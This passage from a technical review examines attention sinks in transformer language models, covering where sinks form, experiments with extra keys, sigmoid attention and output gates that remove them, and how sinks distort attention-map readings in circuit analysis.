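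| Model | Repeats needed | Layer of the MLP block | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | 7310, 8572 |

Setting these units to zero greatly reduced the large values at both BOS and the repeats, so the same units contribute to both. The proof covers any positional scheme that changes only the queries and keys, and does so by a bounded amount. Rotation therefore doesn't cause the confusion and can't prevent it.

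The account has gaps that the table doesn't show. Some words, including "Another" and "dust", never triggered the failure in Llama-2, and Yona and colleagues found this behaviour of the first attention layer only in that model.

Their repair changes a single hidden unit. The model takes the unit's activation from the second position, where there is normally no sink, and uses that value at every later position, including those it generates. Only the first position can then trigger the unit. On five standard benchmarks, Llama-2's scores changed by less than one point. Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on one. The repair depends on the second token being different from the first. If a text without BOS began with the same word twice, the stored activation would be a sink's, and the model would apply it to every later position.

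## Sinks on delimiters and at other positions

In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break in a text becomes a sink alongside the first token. The causal mask can't directly explain this, because a full stop at position 12 can attend to eleven earlier tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups by which tokens develop massive activations. In the models whose attention they plotted, attention heads focused on those tokens.

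| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters (including commas), and words with little meaning, such as "of", "and" and "from" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

A model's positional encoding does not determine its group. The three LLaMA2 sizes all use rotary encoding, but each is in a different group, and the first group contains a model with rotary encoding, one with ALiBi and one with learned absolute encoding. In Mixtral, the extra tokens are mostly in the early part of a 4,096-token input.

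Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, counted sinks in Llama2-7B-chat on 1,800 prompts from 18 datasets. BOS accounted for 48.2% of the sinks, full stops for 28.5%, line breaks for 18.9% and colons for 1.9%. The model has 1,024 heads, so there were about 1.84 million head-prompt pairs. BOS was a sink 1.62 million times, and full stops and line breaks together were sinks 1.60 million times. The delimiter count is roughly what one delimiter sink per prompt would produce, as the grouping above predicts for this model. However, the threshold was loose, since a token needed only five times the average attention to count as a sink, which is 0.5% in a 1,000-token prompt.

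### Why a full stop can pass for a first token

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models lose little information by using delimiters as sinks. Massive activations obscure a token's meaning, but a full stop carries little meaning, and the first few layers can copy it to other positions. This explains why training might favour delimiters, but not how a full stop triggers the MLP amplifier.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose a mechanism that starts with RMSNorm's learned scale factors. Normalisation gives every token's vector $x$ the same length, but multiplying each coordinate $c$ by its scale factor $g_c$ makes the lengths unequal again:

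$$
\text{squared length after scaling}=\sum_c g_c^2\,x_c^2
$$

The result is longest for tokens whose large coordinates coincide with large scale factors, which in early layers include delimiters. Doubling the length of a full stop's vector doubles the length of its query and key, so its score on itself quadruples while its scores on other tokens only double. In heads where these scores are positive, the full stop attends mostly to itself. Its attention output is then close to its own value vector, as it is for a first token, and the next MLP blocks process the full stop as they would a first token.

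The last part of this chain has good experimental support, since Kiya and colleagues turned ordinary words into sinks by making them attend only to themselves in the early layers. The evidence that delimiters do this naturally is observational. Two things also remain unexplained.

The mechanism does not explain why only the first full stop becomes a sink in LLaMA2-7B. A second full stop starts with the same embedding, so its scaled vector is just as long. Its output in the first layer is nearly unmixed whether it attends to itself or to the earlier full stop. The mechanism therefore predicts sinks on many full stops, which fits the third group of models better than the second. A second problem is that Yona and colleagues found queries and keys nearly at right angles in this model's first layer, which should reduce a token's attention to itself. Delimiters may be an exception, or their self-attention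 may begin in the second layer.

A toy model gives some evidence that sinks tend to form on delimiters when nothing marks the first position. Guo and colleagues retrained their one-layer model, which normally uses BOS as its sink, on sequences without BOS. The sinks then formed on the trigger characters and delimiters rather than on the first token. This is probably because a single attention layer computes its keys before the causal mask has affected the tokens' states, so heads can distinguish tokens only by their identity.

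### Sinks that appear halfway through the model

The delimiter sinks in LLaMA2-7B start in the same layer as the first token's sink and last for as many layers. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, describe another kind, which starts in the middle layers and lasts 2 to 22 layers. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, they found such sinks about 1,100, 2,800 and 9,500 tokens into a solution to a mathematics problem. These tokens looked ordinary until layer 22, after which their vectors were far longer than other tokens' and pointed in the same direction as the first token's.

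The MLP block in layer 22 converts certain tokens into sinks. Before the block, these tokens have little similarity to the first token, and after it they are almost perfectly aligned with it. They already form a separate cluster by layer 19, so earlier layers seem to select which tokens will be converted. Tokens that receive a longer vector from the MLP block draw more attention and remain sinks for more layers.

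Wong and colleagues tested 11 model families and reported these secondary sinks in six, all versions of Qwen or its reasoning model QwQ. Ruscio and colleagues' theory of reference points predicts extra sinks in models with slower rotation, which is consistent with the Qwen results. But CodeLlama and several other models also rotate slowly and have no secondary sinks, so slow rotation isn't enough to produce them.

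Secondary sinks were absent or weak in small base models and much more common in the Qwen2-Math models, which had further training on mathematics. Wong and colleagues infer that secondary sinks support reasoning. However, the test inputs were solutions to mathematics problems, so the result may partly reflect how familiar the text was to each model. Wong and colleagues also found that the first token's sink is weakest at about the depth where secondary sinks appear, which suggests that one compensates for the other. Removing the secondary sinks would test both ideas.

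### Models in which no position is isolated

If the causal mask usually puts the sink on the first token, models without one should put it elsewhere, as BERT does. Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's early layers favour [CLS], the marker at the start of every input, while heads in the middle layers favour [SEP] and those in the deepest layers favour full stops and commas. They point out that [CLS] and [SEP] are in every input and that training never hides them, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the". A head therefore always has at least one of these tokens to attend to.

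More than 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes to itself and the other [SEP]. This suggests that [SEP] does not draw attention because it holds a summary of the passage, since its heads should then read the whole passage to build that summary. The pattern resembles the self-attending delimiters in Llama, but it may simply be a result of the sink, since almost every token in these layers attends to [SEP].

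Clark and colleagues then tested how much this attention affects BERT's predictions. For each attention weight, they calculated how fast the training loss $L$ changes as the weight changes:

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{head}_i}\cdot W_O\,v_j
$$

The right-hand side is small when token $j$'s value vector is small or points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. For [SEP], it becomes very small from layer 5 onwards, which is also where attention to [SEP] becomes high. This supports the no-op account, but it does not show that BERT could do without the sink. The derivative assumes the other weights stay fixed, whereas in a softmax, reducing the weight on [SEP] increases the weight on other tokens. For example, in one head that links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP], and without it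 they would have to attend to something else.

Sinks in encoders are also weaker in the first layer. Ruscio and colleagues measured a sink concentration there of 32% in BERT and 28% in XLM-RoBERTa, compared with 80% to 90% in typical models with a causal mask.

Diffusion language models are a more recent test because they have no causal mask but are as large as ordinary language models and use rotary encoding. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) examined three of them. In LLaDA-8B, 37% of the sinks were line breaks, 37% were mask tokens (placeholders for words still missing), and 5% were full stops.

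As the text fills in, these sinks tend to drift right in LLaDA and mostly stay put in MMaDA-8B. In Dream-7B, which started from the weights of an ordinary language model, they often begin at the rightmost mask token and move left, whatever the tokens are. Rotary encoding evidently does not tie a sink to the first position when every token can attend to every other. The exact percentages are less certain, because the printed definition of a sink requires an average attention weight to exceed the others' by 3, and no average weight can exceed 1. If Rulli and colleagues used total attention instead, a sink is a token that receives about four times an even share of attention.

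Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, has a causal mask, but it processes text in blocks and lets each block attend to stored states from the previous block. The first token of a block therefore usually has earlier text to attend to. *Attention Needs to Focus* shows heat maps with the model's sinks on punctuation and special tokens, and attributes this to the block-by-block training. This explanation fits the causal-mask account well, although the heat maps don't give a sink rate.

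### How training moves the sink

Gu and colleagues moved the sink in their 60-million-parameter model by changing the training data, the prediction task and the attention window. In one series of experiments, they replaced tokens at the start of every training sequence with random ones.

| Tokens replaced in training | Sink rate at position 1 | Sink rate at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | – |
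| Position 1 | 27.0% | – |
| Position 2 | 21.0% | – |
| Positions 1 and 2 | 2.0% | 14.1% |

A random first token carries no information about the rest of the text, so the model loses nothing by using it as a sink. That may be why the rate rose to 27.0%. But being uninformative is not enough to make a token a sink, because a random token at position 2 did not become one when the first token was real. When both tokens are random, they are equally uninformative, and Gu and colleagues don't explain why the sink then forms on the second. With more than two random tokens, the sink tended to disappear.

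When a fixed token is at position 2 or 3, the sink moves to it from the first token, presumably because heads can detect that token directly from its embedding.

The prediction task matters because it determines which tokens the model reads but does not learn to predict. In prefix training, the first few tokens can all attend to one another, and the model learns to predict only what follows them. With a prefix of five tokens, Gu and colleagues found that each text had a single sink, with massive activations, which could be any of the five tokens. In a much smaller model with prefixes of two, four and six tokens, Wu and colleagues similarly found sinks spread over the whole prefix.

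A model without positional encoding cannot avoid this spread. Swapping two prefix tokens swaps their states and changes nothing else, so if each token is equally likely to be anywhere in the prefix, later tokens must on average give every prefix position the same attention. Rotary encoding could make attention differ between these positions, but in Gu and colleagues' model it did not anchor the sink at position 1.

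Under window attention, the sink stays on the first token of the text, and small windows prevent it from forming. Gu and colleagues found that when a query's window no longer reaches the first token, the earliest token in the window usually does not become a sink. This makes sense because the earliest token in the window is different for every query and has attended to a full window of earlier tokens, so nothing distinguishes it from its neighbours. Wu and colleagues found the same dependence on window size with windows of 5, 9 and 13 tokens.

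### Do later sinks harm the model?

Yu and colleagues argue that many sinks after the first token reduce accuracy, because they take attention away from informative tokens. In Llama2-7B-chat, they took one head at a time, reduced its attention to these sinks, and shared the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Accuracy on MMLU improved in more than 76.8% of cases, and the largest drop from adjusting a single head was 0.39%. Every head was tested on the same questions, so the cases are not independent and the percentage is weaker evidence than it appears.

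They then built a method called ACT, which uses a small sample from each dataset to choose the heads where adjustment helps and adjusts only those. The table shows how many percentage points ACT added to average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, by the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | No examples | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
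| Llama2-13B-chat | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small, and they shrink when the prompt includes examples. About two thirds of the 2.6-point gain came from one test, COPA. The largest improvement, 7.3 points in Llama-30B, started from an average of 61.9%, below the 65.8% of the much smaller Llama2-13B-chat, so the model may have been handling the prompts badly to begin with. ACT also chooses its heads using questions from the datasets it is tested on, so some of its benefit may come from fitting the model to those tests.

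Rulli and colleagues blocked all attention to the strongest sinks. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Sinks intact | One blocked | Five blocked | Ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Blocking sinks away from the first position didn't help any of the diffusion models on this test, and blocking ten substantially reduced performance. This suggests that these sinks aren't mainly a distraction. On a programming test, Dream's score rose from 60% to 64% with one sink blocked, which is within the margin of error.

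Rulli and colleagues suggest that blocking sinks harms diffusion models less than Llama because diffusion models fill in only the words they are most confident about at each step and can postpone those that the missing sink affects. A simpler possibility is that the test missed some sinks. The researchers chose which tokens to block based on the previous step's attention, so a sink that had just moved would not have been blocked. The test may therefore understate how much these models need their sinks.

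*One Token Is Enough* reports that the moving sink always has the smallest norm of any token, as sinks in ordinary models do, and suggests that its changing position makes generation unstable. The improvement from adding a dedicated sink token with a stable position fits this explanation. It suggests that a sink in an unusual position is less of a problem than one that heads cannot reliably find.

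The streaming experiment by Xiao and colleagues offers indirect evidence that ordinary language models can do without delimiter sinks. Llama-2-7B kept working with only the first four tokens and the most recent ones in its cache. The first full stop would have dropped out early unless it was among those four, but a later one may have taken its place. Sun, Chen and colleagues made the same model collapse by setting the massive activations of the first token and the delimiter to zero together, which leaves the delimiter's role unclear. Zeroing only the delimiter's two values would show how much the model relies on them.

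## What happens when heads are given another way to do nothing

If heads attend to the first token because softmax leaves them no other way to output nothing, a model trained from the start with another way to do so should not form a sink there. Researchers have trained new models with several such alternatives.

### An extra key that belongs to no token

Gu and colleagues gave every head of their 60-million-parameter rotary model an additional key $k_*$ and value $v_*$, which stay the same for every text:

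$$
\text{head}_i=W_O\Big(A_{i*}v_*+\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j\Big),\qquad A_{i*}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_*/\sqrt d}}{e^{q_i\cdot k_*/\sqrt d}+\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}}
$$

In one version, the extra key is learned and its value is fixed at zero, so any attention weight on it adds nothing to the output. The table compares this version with other additions. Both sink columns show sink rates at the usual threshold of 0.3.

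| Addition | Sink on the addition | Sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned token in front of every text | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value of zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

Whenever the model has an extra key, the sink is no longer on the first token. Adding only an extra value makes almost no difference, because it adds the same vector at every position and doesn't give heads another key to put their spare attention on.

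About 59 of the 80 heads used the zero-value key, but only about 15 had used the first token. Evidently, many more heads can use a way to do nothing than learn to use the first token for this in such a short training run. The benefit is small, though, since the loss improved by only 0.01.

Gu and colleagues then gave the heads a worse way to do nothing by fixing the extra value at a nonzero vector. In the table below, that vector is nonzero in only one coordinate.

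| Length of the fixed value | Sink on the extra key | Sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

If the extra key's fixed value has length 20, a head that puts 90% of its weight on that key adds a vector of length 18 to its sum, so it is far from doing nothing. The output matrix could in principle ignore the one coordinate that holds the value, but the head would lose one of its 96 dimensions. In training, the sink instead returned to the first token, and so did massive activations. When Gu and colleagues spread the fixed value over all coordinates, the sink left the extra key at even smaller lengths, with 28.0% of heads still using it at length 5. This is some of the best evidence for the no-op account, because the key was available throughout and only what it added to the head's output changed.

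An extra key in each head also removes the need for massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with a learned sink token in front of the text, and one with an explicit learned key and value in each head. All three performed equally well, but only the last had no massive activations. Gu and colleagues likewise found massive activations on their learned sink token and none with explicit keys. This is probably because a sink token has to pass through the same layers as every other token before it can have a distinctive key, while an explicit key is already in place in every head.

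### A learned term in the denominator

The extra learned score in each GPT-OSS head is a simpler outlet. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as a learned bias in the softmax denominator that "enables the attention mechanism to pay no attention to any tokens". If $b$ is this score, the weights on the real tokens are

$$
A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}}
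$$

This is the same as adding a key with a value of zero, except that the key's score no longer depends on the query. A head can therefore produce almost no output by giving every token a low score. Suppose $b=0$ and a query's score is −8 for each of 100 tokens. Those tokens would still share all the weight under an ordinary softmax, but here they get about 3% in total.

Neither distance nor rotation affects the learned score. That probably matters in GPT-OSS, whose layers alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens. In the windowed layers, most queries in a long text cannot attend to the first token, but every query can use the learned score.

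Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that GPT-OSS has no massive activations and no sinks on real tokens, which agrees with its near-zero sink rate. They averaged attention over all layers, which could hide the few heads that appear to keep a first-token sink on repeated text. There is also no version of GPT-OSS that differs only in lacking the learned score, so the controlled evidence for this kind of outlet still comes from small models.

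### Weights that need not add up to one

A more radical change is to drop the normalisation. Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, and trained the model with and without dividing by the total:

$$
\text{head}_i=W_O\,\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\le i}\text{sigmoid}(s_{ij})\,v_j,\qquad Z_i=1\ \text{ or }\ Z_i=\sum_{l\le i}\text{sigmoid}(s_{il})
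$$

| How a score becomes a weight | Divided by the total | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one (another positive function) | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |
| Learned function that can be negative | Partly | 0.2% | 3.85 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether they divide the weights by their total, and only the one that divides has sinks. The exponential therefore does not produce them. The last model is an exception because it divides by the absolute value of the total only when that value is above 1. A small total stays small, and negative weights can cancel positive ones, so its heads can write almost nothing without needing a sink.

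The sink rate has no natural definition when attention weights don't add up to one, so for these models Gu and colleagues divided each weight by its row's total before counting sinks. This could overcount them, because a head that is switched off would still be counted as having a sink if one of its tiny weights were much larger than the others. The rates were near zero despite this, which makes them convincing.

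The result holds in a model with a billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 (a perplexity of 22.2 compared with 21.5). *Attention Needs to Focus* also reports a small disadvantage at 340 million parameters, where sigmoid attention averaged 46.6% on eight reasoning tests and a standard transformer averaged 47.3%.

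Sigmoid attention produces large outputs at the start of training because a score of zero gives a weight of one half. A head that scores 2,000 tokens at zero begins with a total weight of 1,000. Qiu, Huang and colleagues think these large initial outputs cause the instability that others have reported. Gu and colleagues had no stability problems when they fine-tuned their billion-parameter model.

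*Attention Needs to Focus* proposes a compromise called Elastic-Softmax, which keeps softmax and then subtracts a small amount from every weight:

$$
A_{ij}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\text{softmax}(s_{ij})+\frac{\tau}{i}\Big)
$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ is a learned number for each head that starts at −1. At that value, a head that attends evenly to $i$ tokens gives each of them $1/i-1/i=0$, so attending evenly is enough to switch the head off. The paper reports weaker sinks and an average of 48.0% on the same eight tests. But the full model also adds learned distance biases to its rotary encoding, so the improvement may not come from the new softmax.

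### A gate on each head's output

A gate leaves softmax alone and scales down what the head writes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the weighted sum of values by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$
\text{head}_i=W_O\Big(g_i\odot\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j\Big),\qquad g_i=\text{sigmoid}(x_iW_g)
$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised state at the current position and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. When $g_i$ is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing, whichever positions it attends to.

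They trained variants of a 15-billion-parameter model, with 2.5 billion parameters active per token, on 400 billion tokens each. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later compared gates in their 7-billion-parameter models. The second column below gives the share of attention on the first token in the 15-billion-parameter model, and the third gives the sink rate in the 7-billion-parameter models. Because the columns report different measures from different models, their close agreement is partly a coincidence.

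| Gate | Attention on the first token | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Current state, separate for each coordinate of each head | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Current state, one number per head | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Current state, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Fixed after training, separate for each coordinate | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| Position only | – | 41.1% |
| Token embedding only | – | 31.1% |
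| Applied to the values instead of the output | 29.7% | – |
| Current state, but never below one half | 45.1% | – |

The gates that fail can't turn off an individual head only at the positions where it isn't useful. A fixed gate can weaken a head everywhere, but it can't switch the head off at one position and on at the next. A gate that depends only on position can vary along the text, but it has the same value at position 500 of every document, whether or not the head is useful there. A gate shared by all heads can't turn one off while leaving another on. A gate on the values can't adjust to whether the head is useful at the current position. A gate that depends on the current token helps somewhat, probably because some heads are useful mainly at particular tokens.

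The last row is the cleanest test. Its gate depends on the current state and adds as many parameters as the best gate, but it can't reduce any part of the output by more than half. The share of attention on the first token stayed at 45.1%. Adding a gate therefore doesn't weaken the sink unless the gate can bring the output close to zero.

Removing the sink accounts for only part of the improvement in perplexity. The best gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. The gate that can't go below one half left the sink almost intact but still lowered perplexity to 5.900, nearly half of the best gate's gain. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra non-linearity between the value and output matrices. In the 7-billion-parameter models, perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 with every gate, whether or not the sinks disappeared.

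Gates also make training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without a gate, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with one.

At least one major released model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, uses gated attention, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues found weaker sinks in it than in ungated models. Its largest activation was 38.5, whereas the ungated Qwen3-235B-A22B had values above 1,000 on the first token. Both models still have what the researchers call residual sinks, coordinates that are large at nearly every token. These can't distinguish the first position from the others, so they differ from the massive activations behind attention sinks.

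### Gates and longer contexts

A gate depends only on the current state, not on a match between a query and a distant key. This might help when engineers extend the context of a model that uses rotary encoding. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained models with and without gates to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended their context to 128,000 with YaRN, which rescales the rotation angles. The table gives the models' scores on RULER, a long-context benchmark.

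| Input length | No gate, before YaRN | No gate, after | Gate, before YaRN | Gate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 90.6 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 37.9 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| 128,000 | – | 31.7 | – | 58.8 |

Before YaRN, the gated and ungated models performed almost equally at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did no obvious harm within the trained length. After YaRN, the ungated model's performance fell far more than the gated model's. The researchers suggest that the ungated model's sinks could not adapt to the altered rotation without further training.

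That explanation is uncertain because they had already raised the rotary base to one million. With that base, the slowest coordinate pair in a head of dimension 128 turns by only about 0.16 radians over 131,072 tokens. A sink that relies on this pair should therefore survive with or without YaRN. Measuring attention to the first token before and after the change would show whether the sink fails.

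### Making the first-token sink easier to build

Peng and colleagues took the opposite approach and helped the model form its usual sink. Their main method, Force-sink Masking, reserves 16 of the residual stream's 2,048 coordinates for the first position. Before every normalisation, it applies

$$
h_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}m\odot h_i & i=1\\(1-m)\odot h_i & i>1\end{cases}
$$

where $h_i$ is the state at position $i$ and $m$ is 1 in the reserved coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The first token thus never shares a coordinate with any other token. In effect this is a positional encoding with a single distinction, between the first position and all the rest.

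They compared it with gated attention in models of about 1.4 billion parameters, enlarging the MLP blocks of the ungated models to make up for the gate's parameters. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was below 1% with gates and between 71% and 77% with the mask, compared with 33% to 68% in the baseline. Yet the gates and the mask both raised average accuracy by about two points. The table also includes their other method, which drops the prediction at BOS from the training loss. The gains after 100 billion tokens are averages over the last three checkpoints.

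| Method | Gain after 20 billion tokens, by learning rate | Gain after 100 billion tokens | Gain on LAMBADA after 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 1.9 to 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Mask, 16 coordinates | 1.9 to 2.3 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Mask, 32 coordinates | – | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| No loss at BOS | 0.5 to 1.7 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

Peng and colleagues write that the wider mask and the altered loss consistently outperform the baseline in the longer runs, while gated attention loses its advantage. Their averages don't support this contrast, since all three gains are within 0.1 points of zero. Those averages leave out LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. Every method still helped on that test. With LAMBADA included, the three gains are 0.3 to 0.4 points, and gated attention's is the largest.

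They also conclude that a higher sink rate goes with better performance, but this can't be a general rule, because gated models did equally well with almost no sinks. Dropping the loss at BOS also improved accuracy at the two learning rates where it lowered the sink rate. More plausibly, a model benefits early in training from any reliable way for heads to do nothing, whether a gate or a first token that heads can recognise immediately. By 100 billion tokens, the baseline had developed sinks in 86% of its heads and had mostly caught up.

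The benefit of gates shrank with longer training in one model tested by Qiu, Wang and colleagues and grew in another. In a 28-layer model, the improvement in perplexity fell from 0.10 after 400 billion tokens to 0.05 after 3.5 trillion. In a 48-layer model, it rose from 0.13 after 400 billion tokens to 0.26 after a trillion, although the longer run also used larger batches and a higher learning rate.

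### Needed, or one solution among several

These experiments support the no-op account, but they remove the sink in different senses. An extra key or an extra term in the denominator only moves a head's spare attention to a new place. With sigmoid attention or gates, a head can write almost nothing without any token or parameter absorbing its weight. A language model therefore doesn't need a sink on the first token. Softmax heads that must sometimes be inactive do need some way to write almost nothing, and in a standard transformer they usually do this by attending to the first token.

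Once a model has learned to use an attention sink, the large activations that support it can become hard to remove. Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped activations while training 2-billion-parameter models. A cap of 100 made training diverge in models without gates, while a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003 in models with them. Even without gates, large activations aren't strictly necessary, since other normalisation designs keep the sink and remove most of their size. Capping activations is evidently a much harsher change than using a design that never lets them build up.

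The controlled tests of these alternatives mostly used rotary encoding, with learned absolute encoding in the small GPT-2 models. Testing ALiBi would also be useful because, in a long text, the heads with the steepest distance penalties can't attend to the first token but could attend to an extra key without a penalty. If the no-op account is right, these heads should use that key at least as readily as heads with gentler penalties.

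## How sinks distort readings of attention patterns in circuit work

Researchers who study circuits look for the few heads and MLP blocks that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing an acronym. They often start with attention maps, which a sink can dominate. Most of the misreadings this causes are easy to correct. Ignoring the first token altogether can also be a mistake, because some circuits use the attention it receives.

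### Weight is not influence

An attention map overstates a sink's influence because the sink's value vector is short. For example, a head might put 0.9 of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and 0.1 on a name whose value vector has length 2. The sink then contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the head's output, while the name contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, more than four times as much.

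Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring these contributions directly. They write a head's output as a weighted sum of transformed vectors:

$$
\text{head}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=W_O\,(W_V x+b_V)
$$

Here $b_V$ is a learned bias that BERT adds to every value. Norm-weighted attention is the length of $A_{ij}f(x_j)$, reported instead of the weight $A_{ij}$.

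"Attention is Not Only a Weight" analyzes BERT on 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, measuring each token's contribution by the length of its transformed vector multiplied by its attention weight. [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation had very large weights but generally contributed little. The more weight [SEP] received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the view that attending to [SEP] is a no-op.

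In BERT, rare words had longer transformed vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight. BERT therefore seems to give common words less influence through their values, which an attention map doesn't show. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that norms matched words with their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

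Elhage and colleagues use a similar correction in their maps, but they multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied. That matrix can lengthen or shorten the vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens with low weights can have much longer value vectors. In its example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

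Because the attention weights sum to one, the value bias $b_V$ adds the same vector to the output whatever the head attends to, so an analyst can treat it as a constant and leave it out of the values. Omitting it changes every vector length in the map, however. If a sink's value before the bias is added nearly cancels $b_V$, leaving out the bias makes a short vector look long.

Norm-weighting also leaves out direction. If two tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.2 in opposite directions, the contributions cancel out, but a norm-weighted map would show both tokens as important. One can avoid this by measuring each contribution along a direction of interest, such as the one that makes a particular next token more likely. These measurements can be negative, and they add up exactly to the head's total effect in that direction.

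A short contribution doesn't mean that the model can do without the sink, either, because the sink's key still holds down every other weight.

### Averages and missing columns

A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token at 98% of positions and 0.05 at the other 2% would average 0.93, almost the same as a head that is never active. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is similar, in that it is active only at certain tokens. To find such a head's function, a researcher can pick out the positions where it gives the first token the least weight, or where its output vector has the largest norm, and read the text there.

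Another common remedy is to drop the first column of the map and rescale each row so that it adds up to one again:

$$
A'_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{i1}}\qquad (j>1)
$$

In the invented map for "The cat sat on the mat", the last row gives "The" 0.79 and "sat" 0.09. Removing the first column and renormalizing the row raises "sat" to 0.43, and no other token has more than 0.19, so the verb stands out. The ratios between the remaining tokens haven't changed, so the preference was already in the original map but was too faint to see.

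The rescaling magnifies some rows far more than others.

| Weight on the first token | Factor applied to the other weights |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Dropping the first column and rescaling each row makes an idle row look as strong as an active one, so a head that does almost nothing can appear to have a clear pattern. The rescaled map shows how the head would attend without the sink, but the models Xiao and colleagues tested broke down under that condition. Fading each row according to the length of the head's output vector avoids the exaggeration. Dropping the first column also leaves any sinks on full stops and line breaks in place, whereas norm-weighting reduces them too.

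Sinks cause a related problem when researchers multiply the attention maps of successive layers, as Wu and colleagues did. Such products predict that influence collapses onto the first token, but according to *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), this prediction depends on leaving out the residual connections. With them included, influence is spread broadly and is usually greatest near the two ends of the text. The paper reports that its full theory, which also accounts for content, closely matches the measured influence of tokens in trained models.

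Multiplying attention weights across layers may overstate the loss of information from other tokens when heads have strong sinks, even if the calculation includes the residual stream. Suppose every layer puts 0.9 of its attention weight on the first token, and the calculation gives equal shares to attention and the residual stream. Each layer then keeps 55% of what came from other tokens, so 0.25% is left after ten layers. The real loss would be much smaller, because the sink's value vector is short and adds little to the stream. The calculation should therefore account for vector norms as well as attention weights.

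### Scores need a reference point

Some researchers look at the scores before the softmax, which a sink doesn't squeeze towards zero. But a score of 5 means little by itself. If the sink scores 9, the token gets less than 2% of the sink's weight, and if the sink scores 1, it gets about 55 times as much weight as the sink. Only the gap matters:

$$
\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{i1}}=e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{i1}}
$$

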